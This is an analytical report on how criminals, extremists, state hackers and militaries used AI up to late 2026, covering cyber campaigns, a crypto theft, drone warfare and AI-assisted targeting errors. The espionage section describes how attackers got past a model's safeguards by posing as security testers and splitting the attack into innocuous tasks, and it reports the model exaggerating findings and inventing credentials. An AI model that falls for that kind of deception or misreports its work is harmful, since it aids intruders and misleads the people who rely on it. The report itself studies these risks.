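Somebody who wants to rob a badly protected small firm may therefore already be able to get most of the help they need from an AI model that is free to download. But attacks on well-made software still depend largely on closed models, and the companies that provide those models can still cut off an attacker's access.

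AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields, and there is no equally good measure of the gap between open-weight and closed models in biology. But open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months in general ability, so the best of them probably now match or exceed the closed models of mid-2025, which Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers with the filters off. Their trial can therefore serve as a rough minimum for the help that anyone can now get from a downloaded model. If a future trial finds that a new model gives novices substantial help, the owner of a closed model could tighten its filters the same day, but for an open-weight model the result would be useful only if it came before the release.

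## Recorded misuse by criminals, extremists and state-backed hackers

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect led by the self-proclaimed guru Shoko Asahara, had to carry out all the steps that volunteers in a laboratory trial can skip. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, some with science degrees from good universities, and, by many estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Hardly any other non-state group has got so far with such weapons, yet most of what Aum tried failed.

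### What held Aum back

Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a study that CNAS published in 2011. They judged the sect's biological programme a failure, but thought its chemical programme had been more capable than the subway attack suggested. Aum tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have died. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Aum's chemists did make sarin, and killed eight people with it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, but the factory they built to produce it by the ton never worked properly.

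The biologists' biggest obstacle was lack of knowledge, which is also the one AI could do most to remove. The man in charge had trained in virology rather than bacteriology, and his team seems not to have understood why its products were harmless. He would have got a better second opinion from a current model than from anyone around him.

Practical skill is harder for AI to supply than theory. The chemists understood the theory but still had repeated accidents, and they failed to scale up from small batches to factory production. AI can help someone interpret a failure, but that person still has to carry out the next attempt. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI started sooner but finished no more often than those without it.

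Aum kept its secret badly but got away with it for a long time, partly because the police were wary of investigating a registered religion. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near one of its compounds, and the leaders shut down production. In March, expecting a raid, they had a small, impure batch made in a hurry, which is one reason the subway attack did not kill many more people. AI could reduce the number of people who need to know about a plot, because an attacker who asks a model on his own computer needs one fewer accomplice who might talk. But AI can't hide a factory, and a conversation with a company's chatbot leaves a record for the police.

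Asahara could order a weapons programme and get money and obedience at once, but the sect's members were reluctant to tell him when a weapon was useless. Fear would not keep a chatbot from pointing this out, but its tendency to agree with users might.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors: how often people attempt an attack, how often they succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does. They think AI-assisted planning will probably raise the first two, because it gives people some of the guidance of a group with the security of working alone. They are less sure about severity, since the physical barriers remain. They warn that these judgements cover only the direction of the effects and are not evidence that the effects are large. Aum's history fits these judgements fairly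 well. A small cell with AI could avoid some of the sect's mistakes, but it would have to manage without the sect's money, buildings and staff.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Hackers don't need to manufacture anything, and their record of using AI is much longer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

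Human operators picked the targets. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the important moves, such as going from examining a network to attacking it. They got past the model's safeguards by claiming to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

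Anthropic estimates, from the pace and volume of requests, that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At their peak, requests came several times a second, faster than anyone could type. The estimate excludes choosing the victims and building the system that directed Claude, so it is not the AI's share of the whole operation. In one example of the labour the group saved, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one person could run at least two dozen such efforts at once.

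The group also had to check Claude's work, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group mostly used standard tools that anybody can obtain, which suggests that it gained scale and speed rather than a new kind of attack.

Outsiders have had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust, because the company did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other firms could look for in their own records. Its conclusion that defenders need models like Claude also suits its business. But a company gains little by inventing a story in which spies fooled its product, and later events have made the account easier to believe.

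By September 2026 Anthropic was finding the same way of working among criminals and lone activists as well as spies. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, hackers whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They took the software for a military drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. When security products began to recognise their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders used to gain some time whenever they learned to spot a tool, and rewriting malware this way takes away much of that time.

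In another case, suspected members of the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Over about 34 hours, they collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it. Investigators used to treat great skill as a sign of a government, so this change makes it even harder to assign blame in a crisis.

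Anthropic says these are its most notable cases, so they can't show what ordinary misuse looks like. A broader analysis draws on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that dangerous users now differ from the rest less in technical skill than in how well they organise AI to do the work.

### The rise of autumn 2026

For most of 2026, officials predicted a wave of cyberattacks that they had not yet observed. Software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but on 22 September Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the months ahead. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks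 in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in step with the discovery of flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The two statements can both be true, because victims often take weeks to discover and report an intrusion, and criminals who switch to AI for attacks they used to carry out by hand raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total.

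In Japan the total does seem to have risen. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, but the count includes all breaches by unauthorised access, with or without AI, and one break-in at a supplier may lead several of its customers to file reports. Leaks over about half a year exposed some 260 million personal records, more than twice the population of Japan, which means many people must appear more than once. Paganini's *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (2026) found that AI helped the attackers work on a larger scale, but that they still got in because of old systems and weak security.

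Much of the rise came through programs that connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools and direct the model from one step to the next. Security testers wrote these programs to probe their clients' networks. The most prominent, ARTEX, appeared in July 2026, and criminals and state-backed groups were using it within weeks. Its developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to circulate. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the bureau's notice, describes intrusions in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It also describes thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the data of about 67,000 people.

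Most of the attackers whose systems the FBI's notice describes were using cheap Chinese models, not the most capable ones. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike, which follows dozens of groups that hand decisions to AI agents, also spoke of "older models" whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, someone named the target and asked an agent for a way in, with hardly any other instructions, and the agent found one in 90 minutes. In the September review, Anthropic reported no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The jump in ability that AISI measured in April 2026 therefore explains little of what happened in the autumn. Stricter control of the best models might not have prevented it, and attackers may still improve a good deal.

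British and American officials differ over how much these programs add. The FBI says they let people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once. The NCSC says they exploit no new weaknesses and give a typical attacker no tool that was previously out of reach, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Yet it also calls the result "an uplift in capability", because the agents work faster, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Both can be right, because attackers who can search many systems quickly need no new techniques to harm organisations that had left weaknesses unfixed but had so far escaped attack.

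The NCSC adds that the attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until somebody builds a stealthier program. This partly supports Maschmeyer's argument about automated attacks. But an alarm that a technician reads the next morning is no use against an intrusion that takes three hours. The FBI, which has drawn the same conclusion, wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically and to require a person's approval for payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026).

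On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks but gave no number, which makes their scale hard to judge. Some of the outages that Americans had noticed in the preceding weeks were not caused by attacks, and officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

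### What did AI add to the Binance theft?

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and found that the thieves had hijacked an AI tool.

The AI tool used in the Binance hack belonged to Binance itself. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the victim's AI was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed AI. A company that lets an AI agent handle its systems gives intruders something else to take over, and that agent may have broad access and poor judgement.

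How much AI added depends on what the thieves would have done without it. Suppose they had a 70 per cent chance of finding another way to steal the money. The tool then accounts for 30 per cent of the expected loss, or about $1.9 billion. If their chance was only 10 per cent, it accounts for about $5.7 billion. Nobody outside the group can say which is closer. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for taking about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, when AI agents were still poor at hacking. Their ability to steal that much without capable AI agents favours the smaller figure.

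The same difficulty affects every case in the autumn's statistics. An investigator can often show that an attacker used AI, but rarely that the attack would have failed without it. Uplift trials are designed to test this using a control group, which investigators of real crimes don't have.

### Drones in the hands of armed groups

Armed groups took up small drones quickly and without much help from AI. During the battle for Mosul in 2017, Islamic State used cheap commercial drones to drop small bombs on Iraqi troops. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by drug cartels in Mexico rose.

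| Period | Cartel drone attacks in Mexico |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

Nearly all the growth in drone attacks up to 2022 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year, so chatbots can't have caused it. The cartels bought consumer drones and learned to use them. Kempkey and colleagues also mention reports that men linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train as drone pilots, but the attacks had multiplied well before those reports. They conclude that what such groups have gained from war zones so far is human skill.

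The Mexican figures are still a useful guide to how quickly armed groups can adopt new weapons. The cartels went from a handful of drone attacks to more than four a week within two years. A group that already has drones and pilots could adopt software that steers the drones without a pilot at least as fast, if somebody sold it or gave it away.

### Attackers who asked a chatbot

Investigators of a few violent attacks have found that the attacker consulted a chatbot. On Christmas Day 2021, a young man with a crossbow got into the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged his plan. Tests of a model's scientific knowledge would not have detected this danger, because the chatbot gave him company rather than expertise.

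On 1 January 2025 a US special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He died and seven other people were slightly hurt. The sheriff said the soldier had used ChatGPT in his planning, and called it the first such case he knew of on American soil. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information, along with warnings about illegal activity. As a trained soldier, he may not have needed the help.

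In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. But prosecutors charged another man with supplying him with chemicals, which a chatbot can't provide. Investigators have not shown publicly that the bomber would have failed if he had used a search engine instead.

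In February 2026, a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over violent content but had not told the police, because it saw no sign of a credible and imminent plan. A company may therefore notice a dangerous person and still be unable to tell that person from the many others who write violent things and never act.

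None of these attackers used a biological or chemical weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked research that "could have led" to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) adds that the company had also stopped people from using Claude for weapons software. The phrase "could have led" covers both people who intended to kill and people who were merely careless. An AI company can see what a user asks, but it usually can't tell whether the user has a laboratory.

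### How far to trust the record

Nearly everyone who reports AI misuse has something to gain from doing so. Security firms sell protection, agencies want budgets and better habits from the public, and AI companies want to look vigilant. That is a reason to read their descriptions of the threat sceptically, but not all of these interests favour alarm. The NCSC undercut its own warning by saying that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and it judges in its annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want.

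The gaps in the record matter more than the bias. No report will include the extremist who spends a month with a chatbot, gets nowhere and gives up, or the careful spy who runs an open-weight model and is never caught. Leaving out the failures makes AI look more useful to attackers than it is, leaving out the undetected successes makes it look less useful, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

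By early December 2026 nobody had publicly reported a mass-casualty attack with a weapon that AI had helped to create. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because AI companies began to treat such help as a real possibility only in 2025. If AI has since raised the rate of such attacks to an average of one every five years, there would still be a 74 per cent chance of seeing none in the first eighteen months. If the rate is one every fifty years, the chance is 97 per cent. Somebody who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 43 per cent, down from 50. Ten years without an attack would reduce it to 14 per cent, but only if the models stopped improving, and they will keep improving.

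## Military AI in the wars of 2022 to 2026

Armed forces have used AI in attacks on a far larger scale than any criminal or extremist group has. Ukraine and Russia have put it in drones since the full-scale invasion of 2022, Israel used it to find targets in Gaza from 2023, and the United States used it to plan strikes on Iran in 2026. Most of this software advised officers rather than firing weapons. The two best-documented failures, a missile strike on a school and a false report about a Chinese ship, happened because people accepted wrong information.

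### From data to strike

An American air campaign goes through six steps before anyone fires, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, which follows an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist.

| Step | What happens | How a mistake gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A commander asks for possible targets. | The commander wants more targets than the staff can check. |
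| Target list | Intelligence staff use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of targets, and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. | An entry is wrong, or was right once. |
| Weapon | A specialist matches each target with a munition. | The blast reaches the building next door. |
| Legal advice | A lawyer tells the commander what the strikes would lead to. | The lawyer relies on the label in the database. |
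| Plan | Planners turn the list into a war plan. | Nobody asks again what the building is. |
| Orders | Operations staff send orders to the units. | A correction arrives too late. |

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military, speeds up the second and third steps and assesses the damage afterwards. It suggests targets by comparing classified databases with satellite images and public material, such as social media posts, and then suggests weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, said AI can do hours or days of his planners' work in seconds. Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target.

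A human reviewer is a weak safeguard if every reviewer relies on the same record. If three reviewers consult one database, and it lists a school as a naval building, they will all miss the mistake however careful they are. Speed therefore does the most harm when it removes a reviewer who would have checked another source, such as a recent photograph.

Software can misread images. The Pentagon's Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do considerably better.

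### Ukraine

The typical attack drone in Ukraine costs a few hundred dollars. Its pilot steers by a video signal, which enemy jammers often cut in the last few hundred metres of the flight, so engineers added software that finishes the flight without it. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks the marked shape from one camera image to the next and keeps steering the drone towards it after the signal is lost. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs about seven drones for each hit without the software and one or two with it.

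The pilot still chooses the target but cannot call the drone back if a supposed lorry turns out to be an ambulance. Letting the drone choose is harder, since automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged", Matviyuk, a Ukrainian, told Military Times. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the publication said it leaves the final decision to a person. These companies have a commercial reason to sound responsible, but camouflage also gives them a practical reason to let a person decide.

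Cheap drones seem to have helped the defender on the ground. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's equipment losses, even though most Ukrainian attack drones never reached their targets. Attacking troops have to cross ground that drones watch all day, while defenders can mostly stay hidden. Foch's claim that better firearms favour the attacker is wrong for the same reason. Russia attacked throughout 2024 and took about 4,200 square kilometres, or 0.7 per cent of Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukraine counted more than 400,000 Russian dead and wounded that year, or about a hundred for each square kilometre, though its count may be too high.

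Mines and artillery stopped Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023, when cheap attack drones were much less common than they later became. Drones can also help an attacker. In early 2025 Russian drone crews made the main supply road to the Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region extremely dangerous, and Russian forces soon retook most of the ground there. Drones make movement dangerous, so they help whichever side can stay in place, and in Ukraine that was usually the defender.

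The cost advantage in the air shifted from attacker to defender within a few years. Russia's long-range drones, based on the Iranian Shahed, cost very roughly $35,000 each, while a Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much. Ukraine then began to build interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. If it uses three $3,000 interceptors to destroy each Shahed, it spends about a quarter of what the attacker spent. Ukraine still needs the older missiles against faster weapons, and a city needs enough interceptors in the right place when an attack comes.

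Many of these drones contain little or no AI. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI, by controlling drones through a long, thin optical cable. The war is therefore much better evidence about cheap drones than about AI.

### Gaza

The Israeli army used a system called the Gospel to suggest buildings to attack and another, Lavender, for people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that a machine had produced 100 targets in Gaza in a day, whereas intelligence staff used to produce 50 in a year.

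In April 2024 +972, a magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong about one time in ten. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The officers also said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in 26 working days.

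The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and apply international law.

Part of this disagreement is about words, since each side could use its own terms for software that combines sources and ranks people. The disagreement over the checks is about facts, because 20 seconds is too short for an independent examination. Six officers gave similar accounts, which is substantial evidence, though nobody outside the army can compare them with its records. The officers also said that in the early weeks their superiors chose to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant, and an error-free Lavender would not have prevented those deaths.

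### Iran and the role of Claude

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior American officials said they had used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

Reports differ on what Anthropic's Claude did. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One describes it as an optional addition that makes Maven easier to use and helps its other models work together, but doesn't recommend targets directly. That account explains the mechanism better and notes that Maven merged data and assessed damage before language models existed. But the details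 are secret, and even Anthropic may not know them. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, an Anthropic official said the company had never validated Claude for compiling target lists. Anthropic learned only afterwards that its tools had helped plan the raid on Venezuela in January.

A former senior military official told the same publication that the pressure grows as a war goes on, because after about two weeks staff start to run out of targets prepared in peacetime and commanders want more. However, the worst known mistake of this war came in its first hours, from a list that staff had had years to correct.

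### The school in Minab

At about 10.45 that morning, an hour after the bombing began, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. A Bloomberg investigation in September counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

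The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which still occupied the rest of the block. The New York Times (2026) found that it had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that by 2018 a satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The American target database still listed the building as a military site.

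One American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement was years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected the entry.

Targeters reportedly used seven-year-old images, which would date from about 2019. If the description of the 2018 image is right, even these old pictures should have shown a school. The likely explanation, given in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, is that reviewers with an outdated record had little reason to doubt it unless they compared newer images with older ones. Reviewers who expected a naval building may also not have looked for signs of a school, such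 as a football pitch.

Two other safeguards might have caught the mistake. The first is "target vetting", an optional check on the underlying intelligence that commanders can order. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command used it here. The second is review by the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian deaths. On Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon cut that staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site. Two members of Congress, Crow and Warren, raised the staff losses in a letter to Hegseth, citing a report by the Pentagon's inspector general.

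The old record was the main cause of the strike, but the pace of the attack made it less likely that anybody would find the error. If a careful check of one target takes two hours, checking a thousand takes 2,000 hours, or 250 people working an eight-hour day. Maven cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes, which made it possible to approve that many targets without those people.

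The case against AI in the school strike is that people relied on it too much. Erfan reports that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and it didn't. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed. No published finding suggests that an AI model misread an image of the school or invented anything about it. The headline of Erfan's article goes further than the findings it describes, in which overreliance on AI is one of several failures.

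In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) groups the strike with two earlier ones in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on a misidentified group of people in 2021. A closer precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. Armed forces evidently don't need AI to bomb the wrong building because of an old record, but AI lets them act on many more records in a day, including wrong ones.

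The Decoder mentions a proposal for software that could help find targeting errors by comparing every target with public services such as Google Maps and referring any mismatch to a person. This check would be cheap and would use a source independent of the military's database.

The public account still rests on leaks. Some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike in Iran, but President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the failures went back years and needed further examination. By early July, more than 120 days had passed without a final account (Associated Press, 2026). Lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September a spokesperson said the investigation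 was continuing, while officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months.

### The Chinese ship

The school strike began with an old record, but in the case of the Chinese ship a chatbot generated the false information. Lillis and Cohen reported the episode for CNN on 18 September 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells an incident from the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch, in Hawaii, about the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst put it into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and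 circulated it.

The military prepared to intercept the ship, with armed troops getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

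It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The difference may not matter much. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes a former senior official who said the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

Retellings differ on who found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a Special Operations Command analyst did. But Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a passage from CNN's article that credits officials, who "dug deeper into the report" that the analyst had put together. The Jerusalem Post seems to have misread that sentence. CNN's version is more worrying, because analysts recheck their own work as a matter of routine, while officials who became suspicious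 with aircraft already in the air may simply have been lucky.

The government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not answer CNN. A defence official later told Ornedo that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN. The four sources may also be less independent than they seem, since they could all have read the same internal account.

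Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate both the ship report and the school strike. They also wanted to know whether AI had caused other serious targeting failures that the public had not heard about, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter was based on press reports, so it adds no evidence for either account.

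How close the two countries came to war is a matter of judgement. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks while the governments argued, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. Bad intelligence about a Chinese ship therefore need not lead to fighting, at least when the governments have weeks to sort it out. Armed troops boarding without China's agreement, during another war, would have been considerably more dangerous.

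The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Readers of a rough note can see that its author is guessing, but a report in the usual format looks like finished work. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on the subject with the US Air Force's research laboratory, told Defense One that AI-written text "washes away signals about who the author is". In 1983 Soviet officers could distrust the satellite alarm because they knew it came from a new machine, whereas the Americans who read the ship report did not know that AI had helped to write it.

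A label would help, but probably not enough, because researchers at the Wharton business school found that people rely on an AI model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. Another safeguard is to require two pieces of original evidence before anyone acts. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the Pentagon has principles on responsible AI, but that its organisations use different tools and have no single standard for checking their output. In a memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth had told all of them to hurry.

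As with missile alarms, if analysts use even a fairly accurate chatbot to search for something as rare as nuclear components on a cargo ship, most of its alarms may well be false.

### Admiral Bradley's warning

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads the command where the analyst worked, has warned about deliberate deception by enemies, which played no part in the analyst's case. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that he told a conference in Honolulu that his own staff had played tricks on him with AI, and that an outsider probably couldn't have told the fakes from the real thing. He worried most that if leaders stop trusting digital information, allies will disagree about what is true and find it hard to act together against an attack.

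Bradley also expects AI agents to get into military data and alter it. An intelligence official said that the information available to troops in the field now comes from dozens or even thousands of sources and is updated every 15 minutes. This gives an intruder many places to plant false data. If an honest mistake about a cargo list could put aircraft in the air, a false list planted by an enemy might do the same, and an enemy of both countries would have a particular reason to plant one.

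Still, Bradley argued that AI brings large benefits. He credited faster intelligence and close coordination with the April rescue of an American F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines. He did not say how the rescue would have gone without AI, and a commander is more likely to describe a success in public than a failure. But merging sources quickly is plainly useful when the enemy is also searching for a hiding pilot. A chatbot used the same ability when it merged public and secret information about the ship.

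Commanders who respond to fakes by doubting everything may reject a true message. In the crises of the nuclear age, leaders sometimes dismissed an opponent's real fear as an act. A genuine video of a president promising not to attack is much less convincing if everyone knows AI could easily have made it.

### What reporters cannot count

The known mistakes do not show whether AI has made strikes more or less accurate. Reporters learned of the strike on the school because it killed so many children, but a missile that destroys an empty warehouse by mistake rarely makes the news, so other mistakes may have gone unreported. If the school was the only wrong target among the first day's 1,000, the error rate was 0.1 per cent, which would be remarkably low. The Pentagon has published no error rate for strikes that people planned without AI to compare with that figure.

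Journalists also cannot easily tell whether software or orders led to a strike. The officers who spoke about Gaza described both a flawed list and a high tolerance for civilian deaths, and the bodies found afterwards don't show which of the two was responsible. Every army in these wars also has a motive to praise its own weapons and blame its enemy's. An internal investigation with access to computer logs could resolve much of this uncertainty, so the delay over Minab harms other armed forces too.

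### Has AI favoured attack?

In these wars, whether drones and AI helped the attacker depended on the kind of fighting. In Ukraine, cheap drones mostly slowed attackers on the ground. Over Iran, AI helped the attackers hit a great many prepared targets before the defender could adjust. But the United States and Israel had far stronger air forces than Iran, and would have hit many of those targets without AI. Joshi, quoted in Defense One, saw "operational excellence" in the American campaign but no clear link between the targets and the aims of the war.

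The weaker side can use the same technology. According to Schuler, Anthropic reported in September that someone linked to Iran had used Claude to build a system for tracking American naval forces from public information. The system used signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, along with commercial satellite images. A navy that relies on being hard to find loses some of its protection if an enemy can build such a system with a commercial chatbot.

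Ukraine also carried out the attack that matters most for crisis stability. On 1 June 2025 it launched 117 small drones from lorries near air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps 10. Some of the aircraft were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Pilots flew the drones remotely, and Ukraine's security service said that AI took over when a signal failed.

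In Schelling's terms, a surprise attack on bombers lowers the loss from striking first, because it leaves the enemy with fewer weapons for retaliation. A cheap drone can destroy an aircraft parked in the open but not a submarine at sea, and Russia kept most of its nuclear forces. Governments could restore some of the defender's advantage by building shelters for their aircraft. Until they do, they have another reason to fear a surprise attack in a crisis, and drones launched from a lorry give much less warning than a missile.

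Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. They think this probably speeds up the arms race between great powers. They write that the effect on the risk of war between these powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence, a question they do not settle.

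Their model of escalation suggests that how much time leaders have to calm a crisis may matter more than whether AI favours attackers. The model multiplies the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers become involved on opposing sides, the chance that the crisis escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail. Suppose leaders calm 95 of every 100 such crises. If AI leaves them less time and they calm only 90, the number that get out of hand doubles from five to ten, even if AI gives attackers no advantage.

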